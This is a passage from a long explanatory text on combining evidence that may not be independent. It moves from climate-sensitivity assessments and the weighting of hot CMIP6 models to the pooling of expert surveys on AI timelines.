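The IPCC published its Sixth Assessment Report in 2021, between the original calculation and Lewis's reanalysis. It gave a likely range of 2.5 to 4.0 K (Karlsen, 2023), with a central value of 3 K and a 90% range of 2 to 5 K. The previous report had put the lower end of the likely range at 1.5 K.

The IPCC drew on much the same kinds of evidence, but it compared what each line supported and used expert judgement, rather than multiplying likelihoods, to settle on a range and a level of confidence. Marvel and Webb (2025) explain in *Towards robust community assessments of the Earth's climate sensitivity* that the IPCC had only "medium confidence" in the upper end of the range, largely because not all the lines supported the same upper bound.

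The IPCC's approach differs from a product in how it treats a line of evidence that barely constrains high values. In a product, strong evidence from the ice age can make 5 K improbable even if the historical record is compatible with it. Sherwood and colleagues defend that logic, arguing that a value one line effectively excludes does not become likely again because a weaker line is compatible with it. Under the IPCC's approach, lack of support from the weaker line reduces confidence in the bound. That loses information if the ice-age evidence is as good as it looks, but gives some protection if that evidence contains an undetected error.

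The IPCC's likely range is close to the 2020 result, but the match is poor evidence that either is right. The IPCC's chapter cites the 2020 assessment more than twenty times, and Piers Forster, the chapter's first-named author, also co-wrote that assessment. The two ranges come from different ways of combining the evidence, but from many of the same studies and some of the same people.

### Proposals for the next assessment

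Kate Marvel and Mark Webb, who both worked on the 2020 calculation, have proposed changes to how subjective choices are handled. The 2020 group used one baseline set of choices and tested alternatives separately. Marvel and Webb want the next assessment to include the alternatives in the main distribution and record how the experts settled their disagreements.

Using the last ice age alone, Marvel and Webb show how much the choice of evidence can change the estimate of climate sensitivity. The 2020 group estimated a cooling of 5 K, with a 95% interval of 3 to 7 K. In the same year, Jessica Tierney and colleagues estimated 6.1 K, with an interval of only 5.7 to 6.5 K, and a somewhat weaker forcing. With the simplest energy budget and a flat prior, Marvel and Webb obtain a 90% range for sensitivity of 1.2 to 3.7 K from the 2020 group's figures and 2.6 to 4.7 K from Tierney's. They caution that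 the Tierney reconstruction may be too cold and too confident, because it relies on a single climate model. Still, it shows that newer evidence can raise the ice-age estimate of sensitivity, which Lewis's revisions lowered from 2.6 to 2.0 K.

For published estimates that conflict like this, they recommend a random-effects meta-analysis. This method assumes that each study has its own additional error beyond the one it states, and estimates the typical size of that error from how much the studies scatter. Unlike plain multiplication, it widens the result when studies disagree by more than their stated errors allow. Treating the two cooling estimates as normal curves and multiplying them gives 6.1 K with a standard deviation of about 0.2 K, almost the same as Tierney's figure alone. But the usual form of random-effects analysis treats the additional errors as independent, so reconstructions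 from the same ocean sediments or the same climate model would still count more than once.

The choice of energy budget needs similar care. If feedbacks in an ice age differ from today's, the same cooling and forcing imply a different sensitivity, and the ice-age data alone can't determine both the present feedback parameter and how much it has changed. When Marvel and Webb give both quantities flat priors, the calculation assigns substantial probability to an unstable climate, in which warming would amplify itself without limit. The 2020 group avoided this by using a narrower prior, based on published studies, for how feedbacks change with temperature. Marvel and Webb recommend that future assessors specify a set of candidate models in advance and average their results, giving more weight to models that fit the evidence better.

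They would also use expert judgement only to set priors on the individual quantities in those models. A cloud specialist, for example, would give a distribution for cloud feedback but not for climate sensitivity itself. Readers could then see which beliefs were driving the result and replace the ones they rejected. Experts would also have less opportunity to adjust one estimate to suit an overall answer they favoured. Specialists who have read the same papers will still tend to make the same mistakes, so their priors would contain less independent information than the number of experts suggests.

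## Climate models that run too hot: setting estimates aside

The 2020 assessment did not use an obvious set of estimates, the climate models' own sensitivities. While the assessment was being prepared, modelling centres were releasing results from CMIP6, the sixth phase of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project, in which centres around the world run the same experiments on their own models and publish the output. The IPCC relied on this collection for its Sixth Assessment Report. Many of the new models warmed more than was likely according to the 2020 assessment.

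A model's sensitivity emerges from its simulated physics and isn't set directly by modellers, so a change to one process can shift it unexpectedly. Sensitivities ran from 2.1 to 4.7 °C in CMIP5, the previous generation of models, according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Cold Water on Hot Models*, and from 1.8 °C to well above 5 °C in CMIP6. The US Geological Survey guide *Approaches for Using CMIP Projections in Climate Model Ensembles* (2024) attributes the high values mainly to how the new models represent clouds.

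Hausfather, Marvel and colleagues called this the "hot model" problem in *Climate simulations* (2022), a comment in *Nature*. Their companion article for Carbon Brief, *How climate scientists should handle 'hot models'* (2022), reports that about 18% of CMIP6 models had a sensitivity above 5 °C, the top of the IPCC's 90% range, and 27% were more sensitive than any CMIP5 model.

### The end of one model, one vote

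Until then, the IPCC had mostly averaged all the models and treated their spread as the uncertainty. In *A climate model projection weighting scheme accounting for performance and interdependence*, Knutti, Sedláček and colleagues (2017) explain that this "one model one vote" rule assumes the models are reasonably independent, equally plausible and scattered around the truth, and that their range matches what scientists believe the uncertainty to be. Strictly speaking, none of these assumptions holds. The range would be too wide if it included a model of Venus, and too narrow if every model left out the same process.

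The rule of weighting models equally survived partly by luck, because the CMIP5 models' sensitivities happened to span about the same range as the assessed one. As the climate scientists' blog RealClimate (2021) pointed out, this meant equal weighting did little practical harm. In CMIP6 the two ranges no longer matched.

For its projections of global temperature, the IPCC replaced the plain average of models with "assessed warming." It averaged the results of three published methods that weight models by how well they match observed temperatures, then combined that average with results from an emulator, a simple model that imitates the complex ones. It tuned the emulator to its own estimate of climate sensitivity. According to Carbon Brief, assessed warming by 2100 is 0.2 to 0.7 °C below the plain CMIP6 average, depending on the emissions scenario. Measured from 2015–2020, that is 15% to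 29% less warming.

The IPCC published assessed warming only for the global average, so someone studying rainfall in one river basin still needs individual models. Hausfather and colleagues therefore proposed screening models by their transient climate response, the warming reached when carbon dioxide has doubled after rising by 1% a year. Keeping only the models whose response lies in the IPCC's likely range of 1.4 to 2.2 °C drops 40% of them, and the average of the rest closely matches assessed warming. Screening for a climate sensitivity of 2.5 to 4 °C instead works about as well but drops 60%.

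Although the match makes the shortcut convenient, it isn't new evidence. Both screens select models by the IPCC's conclusions about how fast the planet warms, so the models that pass were bound to warm at about that rate.

### Shared code and common ancestors

Dropping or down-weighting a model changes how many models are effectively counted, but that count was already a misleading measure of independent evidence. Modelling centres exchange ideas, code and whole components, and some submit several versions of one model. Few centres have the resources to build every part themselves, and Knutti and colleagues expected the number of submitted models to keep growing even if the effective number of independent models did not.

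In *Reduced global warming from CMIP6 projections when weighting models by performance and independence*, Brunner, Pendergrass and colleagues (2020) drew up a family tree of 33 CMIP6 models by comparing their maps of average temperature and air pressure for 1980–2014 and grouping models with similar errors. Models with known common origins always ended up together. For example, the German model MPI-ESM1-2-HR has a low-resolution version, two models from other institutes use the same atmosphere component, and a third uses one from the same series. If every model had counted equally, a flaw in that atmosphere component could have been counted up to five times.

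Models that share code can still give different answers. The American model CESM2 and the Norwegian NorESM2-MM have largely the same atmosphere and land components but different oceans. *Regional Impacts Poorly Constrained by Climate Sensitivity* (Swaminathan, Schewe and colleagues, 2024) gives their climate sensitivities as 5.16 and 2.49 K, and attributes the gap to how the Southern Ocean takes up heat. Both are among the best models at simulating today's monsoons. So two models can be near-duplicates for one purpose and disagree widely for another, and a correlation between models measured on one quantity may not hold for another.

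### Weighting for skill and independence

Knutti and colleagues proposed a weight that rewards a model for matching observations and reduces its influence if it resembles other models. Brunner and colleagues applied a version of it to CMIP6. For model i, the weight is

w(i) = exp(−D(i)² / σ_D²) / [1 + Σ exp(−S(i,j)² / σ_S²)]

where D(i) is the model's distance from observations, S(i,j) is its distance from another model j, and the sum runs over all the other models. The constants σ_D and σ_S set how close counts as close. The user then rescales the weights to sum to one.

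The numerator is near 1 for a model that fits well and falls toward zero as the fit gets worse. The denominator counts how many times the model effectively appears in the collection. It is about 1 for a model with no near relatives and 2 for each of two identical models. Each of the identical models therefore gets half the weight, and adding a copy of an existing model leaves the result unchanged.

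Suppose there are three models, A, B and C, and A and B share most of their code. A and B are each 1.0 σ_D from observations, and C is 0.5 σ_D from them. A and B are only 0.3 σ_S apart, while C is 3 σ_S from both.

| Model | Fit (numerator) | Repetition (denominator) | Weight | Projected warming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.37 | 1.91 | 16.5% | 5.0 K |
| B | 0.37 | 1.91 | 16.5% | 4.8 K |
| C | 0.78 | 1.00 | 67% | 3.5 K |

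The plain average is 4.4 K and the weighted average is 4.0 K. Using only the numerator or only the denominator gives 4.2 K, so fit and independence contribute about equally to the reduction here. The twins together count as 2/1.91, or 1.05, models, which is another form of the effective number of lines.

When Brunner and colleagues weighted the real CMIP6 models under a very high emissions scenario, average projected warming by the end of the century fell from 4.1 to 3.7 °C, relative to 1995–2014. The 66% range narrowed by 13%, to 3.1–4.6 °C. The best-fitting model received about four times an equal share of the weight, and the three worst received less than a twentieth of an equal share. Fit affected the weights more than shared ancestry did, since the independence term changed most models' weights by less than half.

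To check the independence term, the group entered one run of a model as if it were a new model. For MIROC6, a Japanese model not closely related to any other, the original's weight fell by almost half, as it should. For MPI-ESM1-2-HR, the original's weight fell by only about 20%, because related models also lost some weight.

They also checked whether a good fit to the past leads to better projections. They treated each of 27 CMIP5 models in turn as the real world, weighted the CMIP6 models by their fit to its simulated past, and compared the result with its simulated future. Weighting improved forecast skill by a median of 12% to 22%, depending on the period and scenario, but made the forecast worse in about 15% of cases. This is reasonable support for weighting, but the stand-ins for the real world are themselves climate models, so the test can't reveal a process that every model lacks.

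Common ancestry among models can distort such tests too. Knutti and colleagues, who first applied the scheme to Arctic sea ice, set σ_D at 0.37 so that the 90% ranges contained about 90% of the simulated outcomes. When they kept only one model per institution, the value needed for this rose to 0.57, and the projected ranges became about 20% wider. The method had looked more accurate than it was because a model is easy to predict when a closely related one is in the sample.

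### History matching

Weighting leaves nearly every model with some influence. History matching is a formal way of discarding models altogether. For each model, the analyst divides the gap between its output and the observation by the combined uncertainty of both:

implausibility = |observation − model output| / √(observation variance + model variance)

The model variance covers natural variability between runs and an allowance for known simplifications. The analyst drops any model whose implausibility exceeds a threshold fixed in advance, often 3. The basis for using 3 is that any distribution with a single peak has at least 95% of its probability within three standard deviations of the mean.

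For example, suppose that measured warming over some period is 0.90 K, with a standard deviation of 0.05 K, and that a sound model could still miss by about 0.12 K. The combined uncertainty is √(0.05² + 0.12²) = 0.13 K. The analyst keeps a model that warms by 1.20 K, because its implausibility is 0.30/0.13 = 2.3, but rules out one that warms by 1.35 K, which scores 0.45/0.13 = 3.5. If the analyst instead allows for a model error of 0.15 K, the combined uncertainty is 0.16 K, and the hotter model scores 2.8 and is kept. The result therefore depends on the allowance for model error, which nobody can measure directly.

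History matching can reject every model, which weighting cannot do because the weights always sum to one, however badly the models fit. Rejecting every model would be informative, since it would mean that the models share a flaw or that someone has understated the uncertainties.

By this standard, screening on the IPCC's likely range is strict. On a bell curve, a 66% range corresponds to a threshold of about 1 standard deviation, not 3. The IPCC's central estimate of sensitivity is 3 °C and its 90% range extends to 5 °C, so if the upper half of its distribution is roughly a bell curve, the standard deviation there is about 1.2 °C. The Canadian model CanESM5, with a sensitivity of 5.6 °C, is then about 2.2 standard deviations above the centre, so a threshold of 3 applied to sensitivity alone would keep it.

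Hausfather and colleagues can fairly answer that they wanted a set of models whose average and spread matched the evidence, and did not claim that the other models were impossible. They were concerned that so many hot models in one collection raise the average. A screen suits that purpose, as long as nobody reads the remaining range as the full range of possible outcomes.

### Using the same observations twice

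Observed warming can enter a projection at several points, so a forecaster can count it twice. Suppose the models alone suggest 4.0 K of future warming, with a standard deviation of 1 K, and past warming alone suggests 3.0 K, also with a standard deviation of 1 K. Multiplying the two distributions gives 3.5 K with a standard deviation of 0.71 K. Weighting the models by past warming already produces this result. If the forecaster then multiplies by the evidence from past warming again, she gets 3.3 K with a standard deviation of 0.58 K. The second step adds no information, but it shifts her forecast and makes it look more certain. An AI forecaster who filters simulation runs by recent data and then updates on the same data would make the same mistake.

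The IPCC's procedure has some of this overlap, because all three of its weighting methods use the historical temperature record, and so does the sensitivity estimate it used to tune the emulator. Knutti and colleagues note that developers already use recent data to build and evaluate their models, so a good fit to recent decades is a weaker test than it seems. They would have preferred to weight models on data up to 1990 and check the forecasts for 2020, but the record up to 1990 is too short and noisy, and modellers already know what happened afterwards.

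This overlap probably made the projections look better supported than they were, without shifting them much. The IPCC averaged the three methods, and averaging, unlike multiplying, doesn't narrow the range merely because the methods agree. The sensitivity estimate also relies only partly on recent warming. In the 2020 assessment, leaving out the historical record moved the median only from 3.1 to 2.9 K.

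A related worry is that the method is circular because models help set the range that later excludes other models. The USGS guide says the IPCC's range "does not use CMIP6 model outputs" and is an independent estimate. That is largely fair, but the guide also lists emergent constraints among the IPCC's lines of evidence. These are relationships between something observable today and future warming, found by comparing many models, so they depend on the models even if the range doesn't depend on the models' average.

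### What a discarded model may still get right

A model that is wrong about global warming can still be useful for something else. Swaminathan and colleagues tested whether the more sensitive of 18 CMIP6 models projected larger changes in extreme monsoon rain, drought and fire weather, in ten combinations of hazard and region. Most models had several runs, so the team repeated the test for each possible choice of one run per model.

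In most regions they found little connection with sensitivity. But fire weather in the Amazon correlated significantly with sensitivity in every combination of runs, and heavy monsoon rain in India did in 78% of them. The correlation was significant in about 4% of combinations for West African rain and for drought in all three regions tested, and in none for fire weather in western North America. The group concluded that dropping models for their sensitivity alone is unjustified and could hide serious risks. Many impact studies use a standard set of only five models, and without the hottest of these, the set would not cover the upper half of the range that cooler CMIP6 models project for heavy rain in India.

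The evidence shows that a global screen doesn't sort models well for regional rainfall. It gives weaker support for the idea that sensitivity doesn't matter there, because with 18 models a correlation must reach nearly 0.5 to be statistically significant, so a moderate effect could easily go undetected.

In the preprint *To What Extent Does Discounting 'Hot' Climate Models Improve the Predictive Skill*, McDonnell and Bauer (2024) tested the IPCC's weights on quantities other than global temperature. They report that the weights improved projections of global average rainfall and of temperature in most regions, but that results for regional rainfall were mixed.

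Hausfather and colleagues had conceded much of this in 2022. They gave drought in the North American southwest as an example where projections differ widely for reasons largely unrelated to climate sensitivity. For such questions, they recommended using all the models but comparing them at the same amount of global warming, such as 2 °C, whenever each one reaches it. Researchers can then use a hot model's projection of a world 2 °C warmer without relying on its doubtful date for reaching that temperature. This works less well for sea level, which responds slowly, or where the speed of warming matters.

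Rare outcomes are another reason to keep the hot models. The IPCC could not rule out a sensitivity above 5 °C, and someone designing a dam may care more about that possibility than about the best estimate. Hausfather and colleagues suggest using the hot models for this purpose, and *Is equilibrium climate sensitivity clouding our judgement* (2024), from the New Zealand research programme Deep South Challenge, also defends their value for "what if" questions. The hot models can show what a world with such high sensitivity might look like, but the share of models above 5 °C doesn't give the probability that sensitivity is that high.

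### Choosing the rule after seeing the results

Climate scientists knew about the high sensitivities before the IPCC decided how to treat them. RealClimate (2019) predicted that the clash between the models and other evidence would cause the IPCC a "headache", and called the rule of one model, one vote a terrible idea. Scientists had known the rule's faults for years, but the IPCC abandoned it for global temperature only when its result conflicted with other evidence. If the new models had erred in the expected direction, or not at all, there would have been less pressure to re-examine them. A forecaster who checks only the surprising estimates will discard too many of them.

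The best reply is that Knutti and colleagues published the weighting scheme in 2017, before the problem arose, and applied it to the older models. Brunner and colleagues then used the strongest weighting for which at least 80% of simulated futures fell inside the central 80% of the forecast, a rule that does not refer to how much warming the forecast shows. Their weights also did not simply depend on how hot a model ran. One of the three lowest-weighted models, MIROC-ES2L, has a sensitivity of only 2.7 K, and the eight highest-ranked models include some with a transient response well above average.

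That defence works better for the weights than for the screens. The screens take their limits from the IPCC's report, and the people who proposed them knew which models would fail. One of them, Marvel, had also worked on the 2020 assessment. A rule set before the results can also fit the past too closely. RealClimate noted in 2021 that the IPCC's previous report had constrained only one projection in this way, for sea ice, and that it turned out to be overfitted. Knutti and colleagues recommend publishing the unweighted results beside the weighted ones and repeating the analysis with other observations, so that readers can see how much depends on the choice.

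The evidence against the hottest models still looks stronger than the case for them, but where to set the cutoff is less settled. Part of that evidence was that the hot models tested had trouble simulating the last ice age. Very sensitive models tend to make the ice age too cold, so a colder reconstruction, such as the one by Tierney and colleagues, would weaken the objection. In 2025, Marvel and Webb used that reconstruction to derive a 90% range for sensitivity that reaches 4.7 °C, which would cast doubt on a cutoff of 4 °C. CanESM5 would still fall outside that range, and Lewis's revisions would put the limit far lower.

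## Expert surveys: many forecasters, shared information

The largest surveys of AI researchers now have thousands of respondents. The strength of their evidence depends on how much the respondents knew separately, however solid a date based on thousands of opinions looks. Two AI researchers have probably read many of the same papers and watched the same products come out, but nobody can trace this overlap the way climate scientists can trace which models share code.

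### Structured elicitation

Expert elicitation is a structured way to get probability estimates from specialists. Typically, each expert first writes down an estimate alone. The experts then see one another's estimates and reasons, discuss them, and revise their own. The organiser pools the revised estimates.

Experts who discuss their estimates gain accuracy but lose some independence. An expert who had missed an important paper hears about it, but if the paper is wrong, everyone now shares its error. The revised estimates usually lie closer together, mostly because of the discussion, so an organiser who wants to know how far the experts agreed on their own has to look at the estimates they gave beforehand.

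IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes a recent study of this kind, although it covered risks rather than dates. Over three rounds in late 2025, researchers at MIT asked 272 experts from 37 countries to rate 24 risks from AI. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read their peers' reasoning and then revise their answers. Anonymity reduces the pressure to agree with famous peers, but it can't remove the influence of what the experts had all read beforehand.

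Roger Cooke's "classical model" weights experts by their answers to test questions. Each expert gives ranges for quantities whose true values the organiser knows, and gets a higher weight if the ranges are narrow and contain the truth about as often as the expert claimed. Experts who score below a cutoff get no weight. This discards some experts' forecasts, but the scores don't depend on their answers to the real question, so the organiser can't use the cutoff to remove unwelcome answers. The method doesn't correct for overlap, so two excellent experts who rely on the same source both get high weights, as two related climate models would under a scheme that scored only their fit to observations.

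The large AI surveys use far fewer of these methods. Respondents fill in a questionnaire once, without discussion, and every answer counts equally. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, came a little closer to Cooke's method when they surveyed people at three AI conferences in 2018. They included four questions about near-term events, such as when self-driving cars would be available, to see how well the respondents could forecast. But they combined the forecasts using a median, which weights good and bad forecasters equally.

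### The AI Impacts surveys

The best-known surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues took part in October 2023, about 15% of those invited. AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the group sent 19,874 invitations and analysed 1,580 responses.

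Both surveys had two questions about when AI would outperform people at everything. One was about "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The other was about "full automation of labour", which arrives when, for any occupation, someone could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions concern what machines could do, whether or not anyone adopts them.

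An occupation is made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Experts' forecast dates for these two milestones should therefore be about the same, but they have never been close.

| Survey | Respondents | Even chance of machine intelligence | Even chance of full automation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
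| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what explains the gap. They note that only the machine-intelligence question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Respondents who got the automation question had first forecast when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and had named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. Someone who has just been thinking about the hardest job to automate may well give a later date for automating all jobs.

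*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, cites the gap as evidence of framing effects, but describes machine intelligence as doing "most human professions at least as well as a typical human", a much easier milestone than the survey's. This description makes the gap look like a sensible difference between an easy milestone and a hard one, when respondents were giving different dates for nearly the same event.

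Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. Half the respondents gave the year by which they thought a milestone would have a stated probability of arriving, and the other half gave the probability that it would arrive by a stated year. In 2023, the forecast for machine intelligence reached a 50% chance after 17 years among respondents who gave years, and after 34 years among those who gave probabilities.

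Adding respondents can't remove shared errors like these. AI Impacts assigned the wordings at random, so the two groups of respondents were much alike, and at least one wording must have moved a whole group's answers away from what those people would otherwise have said. Grace and colleagues note that the statistical error band around their forecast was narrower in 2023 than in 2022 only because the sample was larger, and that the respondents' views hadn't converged.

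A third estimate of when AI will reach human-level performance came from asking respondents what fraction of the distance to human level their own area had covered since they started working in it. Extending that progress at a constant rate gave a median of 19 years, which is close to the 24 years from the machine-intelligence question and far from the 93 years for full automation. Because all three figures came from the same pool of people, reporting the 19 and 24 years as agreement between separate methods could mislead, and nothing in the survey shows that the 93-year figure is the mistaken one.

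The mix of respondents can also shift the whole result. Grace and colleagues checked for participation bias and found that most groups had responded at similar rates. Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI will arrive, so enthusiasts are unlikely to have dominated the sample, but most respondents also had no special expertise in the question. According to Portfolio, the latest survey's organisers think that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues used to select invitees.

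### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly surveys of the same group of people. The group includes computer scientists, economists and other specialists, members of the general public, and superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting tournaments.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the results from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The institute defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. It asked how likely most panellists were to agree before 2100 that such a system exists and, if they did agree, in what year.

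The median expert gave an 80% chance that the agreement would happen, with a median year of 2050, a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047. These dates assume that the agreement happens, a condition that is easy to omit when quoting them. A forecaster who held both expert medians would put the chance of agreement by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%, and would reach 50% only some time between 2050 and 2065.

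The two groups' dates are only three years apart, but both groups had followed the same news. In mid-2025 the institute asked panellists to rate AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale that compares technologies, and it repeated the question in this round. Among those who answered both times, the average rose by 0.20 points for experts and 0.39 for superforecasters, probably because both groups had watched the same nine months of AI progress. The superforecasters' agreement with the experts therefore adds less than a second body of evidence would, though it adds something because superforecasters have different training and better records.

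### Mean, median and geometric mean

AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each respondent's three answers and averages the curves. The result is a mixture, so it doesn't rely on the 1,714 answers about machine intelligence being independent measurements, although a reader impressed by the sample size may treat them that way.

In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 data to see how much analysis choices matter. Fitting a different curve to each person's answers changed very little, but the rule for pooling answers mattered more. The median, which takes the middle respondent's probability for each year, gave lower probabilities than the mean for early years and higher ones for late years, so its forecast was more concentrated. For full automation by 2080 or 2100, respondents' answers clustered near 0% and near 100%, so the mean was a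 middling probability that few respondents gave.

Averaging the years instead of the probabilities works badly because nothing limits how late an answer can be. Among respondents who gave a year for a 50% chance of full automation, the median answer was 70 years away and the mean was about 784,000 years away. The gap was smaller in the 2018 conference survey by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, where the median answer for an AI system able to do 99% of human tasks was 50 years and the mean was 106.

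Some statisticians prefer the geometric mean of odds, which means converting each forecaster's probability to odds, multiplying the odds, taking the nth root for n forecasters and converting the result back to a probability. This rule gives extreme forecasts more weight. In Adamczewski's example, forecasts of 1% and 10% have an arithmetic mean of 5.5% and a geometric mean of about 3.2%. If the lower forecast drops to 0.1%, the arithmetic mean falls only to 5.05%, but the geometric mean falls to 1.0%. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether the forecaster who says 0.1% has good grounds for it. Adamczewski couldn't apply the rule to the survey because many respondents gave probabilities of exactly 0% or 100%, and a single 0% makes the pooled answer 0%.

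He chose the median, with "very low" confidence that it was better than the mean. He also pooled the answers to both wordings with equal weight, which gave a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The 2073 date doesn't represent either group of respondents very well, but using it prevents anyone from choosing the wording they like. Of 20 papers that cited the survey, he found seven that quoted either wording's date. Six gave only the date for machine intelligence, and one gave both.

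### Five forecasters at 30%

Suppose five forecasters start with a 10% probability that AI will reach some milestone by 2035, and each ends at 30% after studying the evidence. All of these rules would return a combined forecast of 30%, which can be much too low.

Suppose five forecasters each start at 10% and move to 30% after studying the evidence. If they all studied the same evidence, the pooled answer is 30%, because four of them have only repeated the work of the fifth. If each studied independent evidence, each has information the others lack, so we can multiply their likelihood ratios. Moving from 10% to 30% takes the odds from 1/9 to 3/7, a likelihood ratio of 27/7, or about 3.86. The product of five such ratios is about 854, which raises the starting odds of 1/9 to about 95 to 1, or a probability of 99%.

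Forecasters extremize a pooled forecast when they move it further from a common starting point than the individual forecasts moved. How far they should move it depends on how much the individuals' information overlaps. If the errors in the five bodies of evidence are normally distributed, equally large and equally correlated, forecasters should raise the ratio of 3.86 to the power of the effective number of lines of evidence.

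| Correlation of errors | Effective number of lines | Pooled probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 99% |
| 0.2 | 2.78 | 83% |
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 51% |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 36% |
| 1 | 1 | 30% |

The forecasters' starting point matters just as much. If all five had started at 50% and each had moved down to 30% on separate evidence, the pooled forecast would be 1.4%. A common form of extremizing pushes every forecast away from 50%, so it would lower the 30% forecasts even in the original example, where all the evidence pointed upward. Extremizing a survey of AI researchers properly requires knowing what the respondents believed before they saw any evidence and how much of that evidence they shared. Nobody knows either precisely, and the respondents have read enough of the same material that leaving the average unadjusted is probably the smaller mistake.

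### Estimating the overlap

*Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (2016), by Ville Satopää, Robin Pemantle and Lyle Ungar, proposes a way to estimate how much forecasters' information overlaps. It treats each forecaster as seeing part of a larger pool of information. A well-calibrated forecaster who knows more moves further from the starting probability, so the spread of her forecasts across many questions indicates how much she knows. If two people's forecasts tend to move together from question to question, they probably see much of the same information.

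Suppose two equally well-informed forecasters start from an expected date of 2050 and each revises it to 2044. In a model of this kind, with normal distributions, the pooled date is 2038 if they share no information and 2044 if they share all of it. If half of each forecaster's information is shared, the six-year shift is multiplied by 2/1.5, which gives a pooled date of 2042.

Measuring how much forecasters' information overlaps requires the same people to answer many questions, and a single survey about AGI doesn't include enough of them. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel could provide them, since its members answer new questions every month. But an overlap measured on questions about next year's benchmark scores might not hold for questions about dates decades away, where people rely on different evidence.

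Asa Palley and Jack Soll propose another method in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared* (2019), which requires only one extra question. Each person gives an estimate and also predicts the average of everyone else's estimates. People know which of their information is public, so their predictions of others' estimates lean toward it. The gap between the average estimate and the average prediction then shows whether private information pushes the estimate up or down.

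Suppose every forecaster in a survey has read a report that puts a milestone at 2040, and each also has private evidence, which on average points to 2030. If they weight the two equally, their estimates average 2035. The survey also asks each forecaster to predict the others' average estimate. Each expects the others to have read the same report and to have private evidence that points to roughly her own estimate, so the predictions average 2037.5, halfway between 2040 and 2035. The simplest correction moves the average estimate away from the average prediction by the size of the gap, from 2035 to 2032.5. This closes half the distance to 2030 without anyone having to measure how much information the forecasters share. The correction fails if people are poor judges of what others know, and it can't help if the private evidence is biased in one direction.

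### Whether people discount repetition

Few readers of forecasts do any of this arithmetic, so it matters whether they discount repeated information by instinct. Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann tested this in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019). Participants estimated an unknown number from four equally accurate computer signals, A, B, C and D. One group saw the four signals directly. Another saw A and the average of A with each of the other three. The second group could recover B, C and D by doubling each average and subtracting A, so both groups had the same information.

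If A is 20 and the others are 10, the right answer is the plain average, 12.5. The second group sees 20, 15, 15 and 15. Averaging those gives 16.25, which puts a weight of 62.5% on signal A instead of the correct 25%. Many participants made this mistake to some degree, though others corrected for it. Most had the math skills to answer correctly, and their answers improved a lot when the experimenters drew attention to the underlying signals.

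In *The Illusion of Consensus* (2019), Sami Yousif, Rosie Aboody and Frank Keil had participants read articles that agreed on a conclusion. In some cases the articles relied on several independent primary sources, and in others they all relied on one. Over four experiments, participants were equally confident in the conclusion in both cases, even immediately after saying that independent sources were more believable. Several writers may choose the same source because it is good, which justifies some extra trust in it, but hardly as much as several independent sources would deserve.

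### Deference among AI forecasters

It is hard to tell when AI forecasters are repeating each other, because a forecaster who adopts someone else's date usually reports it as her own. *Deference on AI timelines* (2023) reports an October 2022 survey in which 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong, two websites where people discuss AI safety, said whose views on timelines they deferred to. Respondents most often named themselves and Ajeya Cotra, who had published a widely read timeline model in 2020.

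The survey was open to anyone and had few respondents, so it can't show how common deference is among forecasters generally. It probably also misses some indirect deference. One commenter suspected that some of the less prominent people whom respondents named were themselves deferring to the prominent ones. A respondent who follows such a person is indirectly following Cotra, for example, perhaps without either of them knowing it.

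Deferring to other forecasters is often reasonable for the person who does it, but it causes problems when others count the resulting forecasts as independent evidence. Suppose one forecaster's own analysis gives 2030 and another's gives 2040. They respect each other, so each moves halfway and announces 2035. A newcomer sees two respected forecasters agree exactly, even though their separate analyses were ten years apart.

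*When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* recommends that people who haven't formed their own view name the person they follow instead of only stating a median. Some forecasters go further and publish a figure close to the one they held before deferring to anyone, keeping the adjusted figure for their own decisions. In the example, the newcomer would then hear 2030 and 2040 and could average them herself. A forecaster's own view is never fully separate from other people's, because it comes partly from talking to them.

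### Errors that ran the same way

In October 2026, Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and is a member of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, compared forecasts of AI progress with about 18 months of results in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. Experts had done better but still underestimated it, as did Todd. If forecasters' errors had been independent, some would have overestimated progress and others underestimated it, and the average forecast would have been close to the results.

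| Quantity | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath (hard mathematics problems), end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro (programming problems), end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
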